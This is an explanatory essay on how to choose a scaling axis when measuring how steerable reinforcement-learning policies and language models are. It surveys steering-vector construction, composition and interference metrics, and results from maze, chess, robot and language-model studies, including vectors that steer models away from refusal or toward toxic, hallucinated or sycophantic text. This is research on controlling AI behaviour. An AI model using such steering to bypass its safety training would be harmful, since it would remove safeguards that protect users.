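# Choosing the scaling axis for studies of reinforcement learning controllability

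## Controllability of a reinforcement learning policy and four meanings of scale

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. After training, people may still want to change what the system does, for instance by editing its internal signals while it runs. Researchers want to know whether such steering gets harder as systems grow.

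If a study finds that steering is weaker in larger agents, "larger" could mean that the agents have more parameters, trained for longer, learned in more varied environments, or performed tasks that take more steps. It could also just mean that they score better. Anyone who wants to use the finding needs to know which meaning applies. For example, a developer who plans to train the same network for ten times as long needs to know how steering changes with training length, and a trend in network size may not help.

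### A maze agent and its training

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into choices of action. For example, a small agent moving through a grid maze towards a marked square observes a picture of the maze at each step and moves up, down, left or right. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy, because it observes the text so far and its action is the next fragment of text. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) steered a real maze-solving network without retraining it.

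After each action the environment issues a *reward*, a single number. In this maze it is 1 when the agent arrives at the marked square and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent arrives or runs out of time. The *return* adds up the rewards from a given step onwards and counts later ones for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as

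G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₖ is the reward k steps later and γ, the *discount rate*, lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so an agent that collects a reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84. The shorter route wins by a little. The choice of γ matters far more for distant targets. A square 60 steps away is worth about 0.55 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.002 at γ = 0.9, and in the second case training gives the policy almost no reason to head for it.

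A *training run* starts from random weights or, for a language model, from a network already trained on text. The algorithm runs the policy for many episodes and adjusts the weights so that actions with high returns become more likely. The run produces one fixed policy. A second run with the same settings but different random numbers will usually produce a somewhat different policy, so careful researchers repeat each run several times when making comparisons.

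### Controllability and three kinds of evidence for it

*Controllability* here means how reliably a chosen intervention changes a policy's behaviour in the intended way without ruining its competence. For example, an edit that makes the maze agent turn left at every junction has a large effect, but it is useless if the agent then walks in circles.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, build this condition into their scoring. A judge model gives each answer three marks from 0 to 4, for expressing the target concept, still following the user's instruction, and reading fluently. They combine the marks with a harmonic mean, so a single low mark lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. Marks of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. They also test each target at three levels of precision, from a general attitude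 down to a required phrase, on the premise that success at the coarse level does not guarantee success at the fine one. Similarly, a maze agent that can "end up in the right half" may not be able to "stop on this square".

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with governing machines and processes, has a stricter definition of controllability, which *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts to models that generate text and images. The definition requires first choosing which inputs the controller may use and which output to measure. The reachable set of a starting state then contains every measured output that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce. The system is controllable on a given set of outputs if, after some number of steps, every starting state can reach all of that set. Controllability therefore depends on the chosen inputs and output as well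 as on the network. The verdict on the same network can change if the controller may edit internal signals where earlier it could only use prompts, or if the measured output is the exact square of a maze where earlier it was only the half.

The formal definition covers only whether a suitable input exists. A person trying to steer an agent also has to find that input, and needs its effect to be proportional to its strength. Cheng and colleagues call this proportionality calibration and list it as a separate assumption behind current methods. The looser definition above is therefore more practical for a scaling study, but it requires specifying the intervention, the behaviour, and how much lost competence is acceptable.

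Researchers gather evidence on controllability in at least three ways, and discussions often run them together.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a steering vector as a linear direction added at inference time to a model's hidden activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Adding the vector doesn't change the model's weights. A common way to compute one is to record the activations on examples with and without some property and take the difference.

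*Composing interventions or skills.* Composition means applying two or more interventions or skills at once and getting the effects of each. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests whether individual steering vectors carry over to new tasks, and separately tests combinations of up to four. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) study interventions that alter the model itself, such as correcting a stored fact and then compressing the network. They call an intervention composable if it leaves the success of the others intact, and they check whether the order of application matters. (Order cannot matter for two fixed vectors added at the same layer, because their sum is the same either way, but their behavioural effects may still clash.) *Will it Blend?* (2018) instead studies agents that combine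 existing skills to solve new tasks, as when a maze agent that can reach a key and can avoid water has to do both. The agent does this by combining a pair of value functions, which are learned estimates of expected return.

A policy that follows instructions takes the goal as part of its input. Murphy writes this goal-conditioned policy as π(a|s, g), where the probability of action a depends on the state s and the goal g. The person in charge controls the policy by changing g, without modifying the network.

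A trend in one of these need not appear in another, and there is reason to expect them to differ. Training rewards a goal-conditioned policy for responding to g, so more training should improve that response, but the reward does not depend on how the policy responds to a vector added midway through the network after training. A policy could become better at following instructions while a vector of fixed size changes its behavior less, or each vector could keep working alone while pairs of them interfere more. Inferring one trend from another requires a further premise, for example that the instruction and the vector act through the same internal feature.

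### Four candidate axes, and measured performance

A *scaling axis* is the quantity on the horizontal axis of a scaling study, the thing that is supposed to be growing.

**Parameter count (N)** is the number of trained weights, which ranges from thousands in toy agents to trillions in the largest language models. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, varied it from 1/64 to 8 times that of a default network in several video games. A network can grow wider or deeper, so the count alone doesn't determine its shape. Some designs use each weight many times per decision, and others use only a fraction of their weights. To compare such designs, Hilton and colleagues suggest measuring size by the number of arithmetic operations in one pass through the network.

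**RL compute (C)** is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. It is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation, or in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. For a policy trained from scratch, Hilton and colleagues take C as proportional to N × E, where E is the number of environment interactions, or steps of experience. This estimate excludes the computation used to run the environment, which can be large when the environment is a detailed simulator. It also excludes a language model's earlier training on text, so a very large model may have received little RL compute.

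**Environment complexity** is how varied and difficult the situations are. It has no agreed unit, so researchers use proxies such as the number of different mazes, their size, or the kinds of object in them. Many games generate a new level at random for each episode. Murphy treats these levels as draws from a family of related problems, so the breadth of the family is one possible measure. Hilton and colleagues used the "easy" and "hard" modes that come with their games. Those labels don't specify how much harder "hard" is than "easy", and researchers would have to decide that before fitting a slope.

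**Task horizon** is the number of steps between an action and the outcome that matters. Its measured value depends on the formula used and the length of a step, although it looks like the easiest of the four to measure. Many authors infer it from the discount rate γ. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that an agent takes account of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Hilton and colleagues define a horizon length h by γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), which gives 199 steps at the same discount rate. They also suspect that γ sets only an upper limit, since the rewards an agent is currently learning from may arrive much sooner. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.95 amounts to two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. Halving the length of a step would double the horizon in steps, even though the task stays the same.

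**Measured performance** is the fifth candidate and, unlike the other four, is an outcome. Its units depend on the test the researcher picks, and might be mean return, success rate, or a rating from matches against other players. These scales can be uneven. Hilton and colleagues point out that in StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach a return of 5 or 10, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. They correct for this by converting the return back into FLOPs, using *intrinsic performance*, the least compute with which any model in a family reaches that return.

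### Changes in training and changes at test time

In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) distinguish control methods that change a model's weights by retraining from those that correct its internal states while it runs. The same distinction applies to the scaling axes, because a change made in training produces a different policy, while a change made only at test time puts the same policy into a different situation.

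| Axis | Changed in training | Changed only at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | A different network | Not available: adding or removing weights changes the policy |
| RL compute | A longer run, or a later snapshot of one run | Not available: computation spent while answering is a separate quantity |
| Environment complexity | A policy with experience of more varied mazes | The same policy in harder mazes |
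| Task horizon | A policy that learned from more distant rewards | The same policy, starting farther from the target |
| Measured performance | Follows from the other changes | A new score for the same policy on a new test |

The effect of horizon on controllability depends on whether horizon is varied at test time or in training. Suppose a steering vector keeps the maze agent on the intended course with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, and a single slip makes the attempt fail. Steering then succeeds 82% of the time over 20 steps but only 13% over 200, although the policy is the same. Training on 200-step mazes would produce a different policy, which may represent its target differently and could have a per-step probability higher or lower than 0.99. A graph labelled "horizon" could show either experiment. The discount rate γ matters only in training, because changing it has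 no effect on what the policy does once the weights are fixed.

### Scaling laws and axes that move together

A *scaling law* is an empirical rule for how a measured quantity changes as a system grows. The usual form is a power law, y = a·xᵇ. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b·log x, which is a straight line with slope b on logarithmic axes. If the effect of a steering vector followed a power law in parameter count with b = −0.3, every tenfold increase in parameters would roughly halve the effect, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5.

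Measures of control do not always fit this form. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rising straight line must eventually flatten. A steering vector can also push behaviour the wrong way, and a negative effect has no logarithm. Researchers may then have to plot the raw effect against the logarithm of size. A straight line on that graph describes a different law, in which the effect is linear in the logarithm of size.

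A good fit also doesn't show what caused the trend. Suppose a researcher compares two networks, one with ten times as many parameters (N) as the other, and trains the larger one on ten times as many steps of experience. Compute (C) rises a hundredfold, and the steering effect halves. The log-log slope is −0.30 against N and −0.15 against C. A third network is then planned, ten times larger again but with no extra experience. If size caused the fall, the effect should halve again; if experience caused it, the effect should not change; and if both contributed equally, it should drop to 71% of its current value. The data fit all three explanations. In less tidy cases, a trend can even rise on one axis and fall on another.

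Researchers set N and E themselves, so they can break this tie by training networks of several sizes for several lengths of time. But C is the product of N and E, so they cannot vary N while holding both E and C fixed. Raising N increases compute if E is fixed and reduces experience if C is fixed. "The effect of parameter count" can therefore mean two different quantities, and a study has to specify which one it measured.

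Environment complexity and task horizon are confounded because bigger mazes tend to have longer paths. With some effort, a designer can separate them, for instance by adding new kinds of obstacle while keeping the distance to the target constant. Researchers can't adjust performance directly. To get a better-scoring policy, they have to change its size, training or environment, so any trend plotted against the score includes the effects of whichever of those changed.

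## How steering and composition are tested

A scaling study needs a measure of how well steering works, and another of how well two interventions combine, to plot against its chosen axis. Researchers largely agree on how to build a steering vector, but they agree much less on how to score one. The choice of scoring method can create or hide a trend.

### Making and applying a steering vector

To make a steering vector, a researcher picks one layer, runs the network on inputs that have some feature and on matching inputs that lack it, and subtracts the average activations:

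v = (mean activation with the feature) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose a layer has three numbers, which average (4, 1, 2) over inputs with the feature and (1, 1, 3) over inputs without it. Then v is the difference, (3, 0, −1). The two sets of inputs need to match closely in other respects, because any other difference between them also ends up in v.

To apply the vector, the researcher runs the network on a new input, replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv, and computes the remaining layers as usual. The coefficient α sets the strength. Setting α = 1 adds the full difference, α = −1 subtracts it, and α = 0 changes nothing.

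The amount of data used to compute v varies widely. Mini and colleagues needed only one maze, with and without its target. For *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, language models wrote about 5,000 responses per writing style, and a judge model removed those that failed to show or avoid the style as intended.

### The maze study

Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The target was a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five region at the top-right corner during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner anyway. An experimenter can therefore try to strengthen or weaken its tendency to go to either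 destination. The natural place to measure the choice is the *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 whose activations track the cheese. They tested this by replacing those channels' activations with values recorded in a different maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, plus a little other information.

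They then tried to send the network to squares of their choosing. Setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5, at the grid position matching the chosen square, was often enough. To score this they used the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If every step has the same probability p, then P equals p for a path of any length. Editing one channel gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares in 13 × 13 mazes, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese outside these eleven channels.

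These figures are easy to misread as success rates. If each of ten steps had probability 0.647, the agent would complete the path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time, against 2.6% at 0.695. Over twenty steps the chances are about 0.02% and 0.07%, so the ratio between the two edits grows from two to four. Actual arrival rates would be higher, since an agent can wander and still arrive. Path length will therefore appear to have no effect in a study that reports P, even though longer paths sharply reduce the rate of direct arrivals.

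Retargeting still got worse as the target moved away from the network's usual route to the top-right corner, and as mazes got larger. Given the metric, path length alone cannot explain this, so the typical per-step probability must have fallen. Part of the decline existed before any edit, because the unedited network was also less likely to walk to squares far from its usual route. The ratio of edited to unedited probability stayed above 1 at every distance.

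Each steering vector worked in only one direction. The *cheese vector* is the activation with cheese in the maze minus the activation without it, both taken with the agent at its starting square. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector sharply reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. The *top-right vector* compares activations in the original maze with those in a version where a path reaches further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not push the network away. Mini and colleagues tried other coefficients and found no appreciable difference.

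Subtracting the cheese vector may work because it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it may fail because the network already detects the cheese, so a second copy of the signal may add little. A study that tested only addition would have scored this network as uncontrollable.

There is much less evidence on composition. Mini and colleagues added the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector, and one figure in an appendix shows the network ignoring the cheese and heading for the corner. They were surprised that the vectors did not interfere. However, the two goals hardly compete, since turning away from the cheese at a decision square usually means turning towards the corner. The figure shows that two vectors can work together, but it covers one network of one size and is qualitative, so it provides no quantity to plot against scale.

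### Dose–response curves

A *dose–response curve* plots the size of the steering effect against the strength of the intervention. Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, measured a clean one on a robot navigation policy that sometimes writes out its reasoning before it moves. With an unfamiliar camera, the policy did this only about 3% of the time. A vector that pointed from "act" towards "reason" changed the rate as follows:

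| Strength α | Steering vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.6% |

The random vector is an important control because any large enough push can change behaviour. Here it shows that the direction mattered. The curve's slope also changes with strength. Between α = 0.5 and 1 the rate climbs by 70 percentage points per unit of strength, but between 2 and 4 it climbs by only 5 because it reaches 100%. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) therefore argues for comparing the horizontal shift between curves instead of their slopes. The shift is how much more strength one setting needs to produce the same effect as another.

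On a real robot, the same method raised success from 37.2% to 74.4% of trials. However, an operator switched the steering on only after the unsteered robot had failed, so the higher figure includes a second chance, and Oliveira Makowski and colleagues do not report a comparison in which the unsteered robot also got one.

Many curves also fall after a peak. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a language model's expression of a trait rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined, while the coherence of its text fell throughout. A test at only one strength could land on either side of such a peak. Two models with equally high peaks may also have usable ranges of different widths, which matters to anyone who can't tune the strength precisely.

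### A measure of interference

Let E(A) be the effect of intervention A: the score with A minus the score with no intervention. Interference is then

I = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

The value of I is zero when the combined effect of two vectors equals the sum of their separate effects, negative when it is smaller, and positive when it is larger. Suppose the maze agent heads for the corner with probability 0.20 when unsteered, 0.35 with vector A, 0.40 with vector B and 0.45 with both. The effects are 0.15 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.25 for both, so I = 0.25 − (0.15 + 0.20) = −0.10. Calculating I requires all four conditions, and studies of composition often omit some of them.

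A negative I does not prove that the vectors interfere with each other inside the network. *tSymPerturb converts longitudinal symptom networks into time-indexed intervention strategies* (2026), a statistical paper from outside AI, uses the same contrast and shows that it is exactly zero in a linear model. A real interaction can make it non-zero, but so can a constraint or a nonlinear transformation of the outcome.

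A ceiling on the score is such a constraint. Suppose a judge model scores a trait from 0 to 100, and the scores are 60 without steering, 90 with vector A, 85 with vector B and 100 with both. Then I = 40 − 30 − 25 = −15. The effects of the two vectors might have added in full, but that would have required a score of 115, which is above the scale's maximum.

Probabilities cause a subtler version of the problem because they flatten out gradually. Suppose each of two vectors multiplies the odds of heading for the corner by 4, and both together multiply them by 16. On the scale of log-odds, their effects add exactly. On the scale of probability they appear to interact, and the sign depends on where the agent started:

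| Unsteered | A alone | B alone | Both | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.64 | +0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | −0.16 |

This is a serious problem for scaling studies because if larger or longer-trained policies start from a higher score, interference will seem to grow with scale even though the vectors combine just as before. Reporting I in log-odds as well as in probability helps, although using log-odds assumes that effects should add on that scale. It is safer to also choose test cases in which neither vector alone brings the score near the limit.

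Measuring the vectors instead of the behaviour has the same difficulty. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) uses an "interference ratio", the length of the combined change in activations divided by the sum of the separate lengths. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length have a ratio of 0.71, even though neither cancels any part of the other. The paper's steering directions were nearly unrelated, but the interventions still interacted when applied together.

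### When subtraction misses the decision

Steering can also be weak because of how the steering vector is built. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small policy to cross a grid with an upper and a lower route, then tried to make it prefer one. The standard approach takes activations from trips along the upper route and subtracts activations from trips along the lower one. Both trips begin at the same fork with the same observation, so this network's activations there are identical and their difference is zero. A vector built from later steps, after the trips diverge, reflects where the agent ended up, and adding it at the fork does little to change the decision.

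The cheese vector avoids this problem because Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from what the network observed and left the agent where it was. Many behaviours people want to steer have no visible marker like the cheese.

Poupart and colleagues' alternative borrows from the training algorithm. For each recorded action, they compute how the activation would have to change to make that action more likely. They then weight this direction by how much better than average the outcome was, and take the mean:

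v = mean of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a|o)

Here G is the return under the new preference, and b is a baseline such as the average return. The gradient ∇ₕ gives the direction in activation space that most increases the probability of action a given observation o. At the fork, "up" and "down" have different gradients even though the activations are the same.

The unsteered policy took the upper route with probability 0.43. The subtraction method left this at 0.41, and a random vector left it at 0.45. Policy gradient steering raised it to 0.82, close to the 0.86 from retraining the weights, and the average path grew only slightly, from 4.36 steps to 4.54. Steering toward the lower route raised that route's probability from 0.57 to 0.83. In simulated football, the same method raised a team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, while a random vector left them at about 6. Results varied widely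 between matches.

Robot arms show a similar gap between methods. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared adding a single vector with applying a filter that strengthens or weakens many directions at once, according to whether they appear in successful or failed attempts. On ten long kitchen tasks, the policy succeeded 43% of the time without steering, 47% with the added vector, and 80% with the best version of the filter. These policies learned mainly from recorded data rather than by reinforcement learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. It does show that a poor score for one steering method is weak evidence of how steerable a policy is.

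Miao and colleagues also had to use early training checkpoints for some tests, because the fully trained policies produced too few examples of failure. Gains were smaller on tasks where the policy already did well. Anyone repeating the experiment at several stages of training would have to distinguish this ceiling effect from a real loss of control.

### Composition in chess and in writing

Poupart and colleagues also give the most quantitative test of composition in a game-playing policy. They built separate vectors for three chess tactics (forks, pins and skewers), each from 40 puzzles, and measured the gain in the log-probability of the correct move. Each vector alone produced an average gain of 0.40 on its own tactic. With all three active, the average gain was 0.80. They summarise this as *retention*, the gain on a tactic with other vectors active divided by the gain from its own vector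 alone. The lowest retention across tactics was about 1.5.

Retention can exceed 1 without any interference between vectors, although Poupart and colleagues take such values as a sign of constructive interaction. Suppose the fork vector raises the fork score by 0.4, and the pin and skewer vectors each raise it by 0.1. If the effects add, the total is 0.6 and retention is 1.5, with zero interference. Distinguishing interference from added effects would require measuring how each vector affects the other tactics.

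Some indirect evidence suggests that the vectors overlap. Poupart and colleagues set each vector's strength so that it changed the policy's move probabilities by 0.1 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Under the approximation they used to set the strengths, three unrelated vectors applied together would change the policy by 0.3, and three identical ones by 0.9. The measured change was 0.69. Perhaps all three vectors partly encode something general, such as "look for a tactical move".

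They repeated the test on policies that imitate human players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. The lowest retention was 1.57, 1.53 and 1.61 respectively, which shows no clear trend with skill. But these policies learned by imitation, and the ratings are those of the players they copied.

Results from language models are less encouraging. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tests four ways of combining two style vectors, one of them at two different layers, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The table shows the change in trait expression compared with each vector alone, and the coherence of the resulting text. Trait expression and coherence are both scored from 0 to 100. In the study, a coherence score below 75 means the text is somewhat incoherent.

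| Method | Qwen: trait change | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait change | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Apply at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

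Every method loses trait expression when vectors are combined, and with four vectors most methods produced little or none of the requested styles. Some of this loss is probably due to dilution rather than interference, because averaging two vectors halves the strength of each and averaging four cuts it to a quarter. In the equal-length methods, the strength setting gives each vector a coefficient of about 1 in a pair and about 0.5 in a set of four, while the initial search for single vectors ran from 1 to 5. Coherence also rose as more vectors were averaged, as would be expected if each vector were applied more weakly.

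Dilution can't explain the results in the top two rows, where the vectors keep their full strength (apart from any overlap removed). The models there lost both the traits and their coherence, which looks more like the effect of steering too strongly. To isolate interference, the experiment would also need to test each vector alone at the reduced strength, and a single vector as large as the combined vector.

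### Why layer and strength need fresh tuning at each scale

The same steering coefficient can produce different relative changes in different networks, because their activations differ in length. Adding a vector of length 10 to an activation of length 50 is a 20% change, but adding it to one of length 200 is only a 5% change. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that activation length increases with model size, so a study that uses the same raw coefficient throughout would steer its larger models with relatively smaller changes, which could make them seem harder to steer. The effect of a coefficient also varies with depth within a model. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), moving two layers deeper in a 2-billion-parameter model made the same set of coefficients about 2.5 times as strong, and the text became incoherent.

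The settings researchers choose differ accordingly. For three steering methods in *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), the best coefficient fell from 20 for Gemma-2B to 2 for Gemma-7B, and the chosen layer moved from 10 to 17. Factors other than size also matter. The equal-length averages in the table above used strengths of 30 and 58 for Qwen but 4 and 8 for Llama, which is about the same size.

One remedy is to state strength as a fraction c of the activation's own length, so that the edited activation is h + c‖h‖v̂, where v̂ is the vector rescaled to length 1. This puts strengths in comparable units, but equal fractions may have different effects. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) used another natural unit, the amount by which the activation changes when a language model actually switches tasks. The effective vectors were 77 times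 that size in one model and 26 times in another. Scaled down to that size, they produced less than 2% of the reference effect in both models.

Poupart and colleagues instead fix how far the behaviour may move. They set

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

where ε is the permitted KL divergence and F, the Fisher matrix, records how sensitive the action probabilities are to small changes in the activations. In the gridworld, a target of 0.1 gave a measured change of 0.097. With this unit a scaling study can ask how much of the intended effect each policy gives for the same total disturbance.

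None of these units determines which layer to steer. Layer 10 is a different stage of the computation in a network with twice as many layers, and even a layer at the same relative depth may serve a different function. The choice of layer can greatly affect composition. In the chess policy's first residual block, the three tactic vectors averaged a gain of 0.42 alone and 0.77 together. In its last block, with the same strength budget, they averaged 0.15 alone and 0.10 together. A researcher who steered only the last block would have concluded that the tactics interfere with each other.

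Each policy needs its own search over layers and steering strengths. The search effort should be the same for every policy size, and the final scores should come from situations that the search did not use. The resulting curve shows how well a careful operator could steer each policy after retuning. An operator who wants to reuse last year's settings on a new model needs the curve measured without retuning, which could fall steeply while the tuned curve stays flat.

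## The case for parameter count

Parameter count is the easiest axis to measure. A researcher knows the number of weights before training starts, and that number doesn't depend on the environment, the reward or the test. Several developers also publish families of language models that share a design and differ mainly in size, so a team that can't afford to train models can still compare a small network with one forty times larger.

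Size is also directly relevant to steering, because a network's dimensions determine how many numbers the activations at a layer contain and how many later layers process them after a steering vector is added. Longer training can change what those numbers represent, but not how many there are. If steering gets harder because of how networks store goals, the amount of storage is a plausible cause.

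### How size could help or hinder steering

A wider layer may be easier to steer because its feature directions can overlap less. Adding a vector for one feature disturbs another to the extent that their directions overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Steering vectors should therefore have fewer side effects in a wide network and interfere less with each other.

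The gain is slow as parameter count grows. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, has roughly 12Ld² parameters in L layers of width d. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) lists Llama 2 7B as having 32 layers of width 4,096, for which the formula gives 6.4 billion parameters. If depth and width grow in proportion, the parameter count N grows as d³ and the typical overlap shrinks as N^(−1/6), so ten times as many parameters reduce it by about a third. If all the growth goes into depth, the overlap doesn't shrink, and a network that uses its extra width to store more features may gain nothing either.

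Separable features are also not sufficient for steering. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-2B. The classifiers distinguished the answers to a task with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. When the task was to continue a sequence such as the months of the year, steering raised the target word's probability by 0.004 at the layer where the classifier was most accurate, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best. Success depended on whether the vector pointed in a direction that the network's output stage turns into the target word. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reports that across 50 behaviours, measures of vector separation did not predict steering success.

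The opposing mechanism is redundancy. A larger network may compute the same answer in several places, so a vector added at one layer changes only some of them and later layers restore the original answer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that this may happen with factual knowledge. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that the extra computation in larger models drowns out the vector. If each later layer removed 2% of the remaining change, 67% of it would be left after 20 layers and 30% after 60.

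### Steering results across model sizes

Ali and colleagues found that steering weakened with size. They gave the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2 multiple-choice questions in which one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. They tried a refusal vector at every layer, one layer at a time, and recorded the largest change in the probability of the refusing answer. They fitted this peak effect y, for a model with x billion parameters, with

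y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline occurs between 7B and 13B. The close fit is weak evidence for the formula, because the formula has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models. It also fails outside their range, since it predicts a change of 1.66 for a 1B model and a probability cannot change by more than 1.

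Billa's results on the Pythia family seem at first to show the opposite. Billa tested five model sizes on 23 pairs of opposed concepts, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts classed as steerable, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The number of steerable concepts rises and then levels off after 2.8B, but Billa classes concepts as steerable using a test that involves no steering. The test applies the network's output stage to each intermediate layer, and a concept passes if some layer already gives the right word for more than 10% of prompts. The second row, which measures steering itself, more than triples between the smallest and largest models, but the whole gain is reached by 410M, and a model 17 times larger does no better. The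 Pythia data are therefore good evidence that concepts become easier to read out as models grow, but much weaker evidence that they become easier to steer.

The readout test's scores on a 1.5B Qwen model predicted which concepts would respond to steering in Llama 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Testing a small model may therefore help identify which concepts are worth steering in a larger one, even if it can't predict how strong the effect will be.

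*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi et al., 2026) compared the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-2. Both models were steered to write unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated or sycophantic text, using four ways of computing the steering vector. Each result was scored for utility, the harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and variety of vocabulary. The smaller model scored higher in 14 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method. The difference was statistically significant in the smaller model's favour in eight combinations and in the larger model's favour in two.

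*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), the broadest study, found the opposite. It steered summaries written by 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, from 0.6B to 70B parameters. It reports that larger models responded more strongly to steering and kept their text quality at strengths that badly damaged the text of smaller ones. Prompting improved even faster with size, giving weaker control than steering in small models but catching up in larger ones. The measured effect of size can therefore depend on the control method within the same set of models.

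*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test that asked Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering them with a vector that pointed from "hawk" towards "owl". Five simple coding questions checked whether the steering had damaged the model. Smaller models could be steered to a wrong answer and still write code, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, the range of steering strengths that changed the answer without making the model incoherent also narrowed as model size increased.

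### Why the sign differs

Gemma 3 models appear in both of the last two results, so the model family can't fully explain the difference. The targets also differed. A summary can be good whether it is cheerful or gloomy, but a factual question has one right answer, which a larger model has probably learned more firmly. The post's author accepts that false facts may be unusually hard targets. Braun and colleagues also had trouble steering towards toxicity, which safety training suppresses. Toxicity typically appeared only at steering strengths that ruined the text. Size may therefore help when a vector selects among things the model does readily, and hurt when the vector opposes something the model has learned firmly.

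Measuring success as a percentage can make steering seem to weaken as models grow, just as it can create apparent interference. If a vector lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1 in every model, a small model that refuses 80% of the time drops to 60%, while a larger one that refuses 98% of the time drops only to 95%. This effect may have influenced the Llama 2 results. In all three sizes, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it, and Ali and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had already pushed refusal close to its maximum.

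Including fluency in the score can reverse a trend only if success and fluency move in opposite directions, and Deshpande and colleagues found the 7B model ahead on success alone. The choice to include or omit fluency matters more for the studies by Ali and colleagues and by Billa, whose size comparisons use only answer probabilities. If larger models tolerate stronger vectors, as Braun and colleagues found, an operator could steer them harder, and those two comparisons don't account for that.

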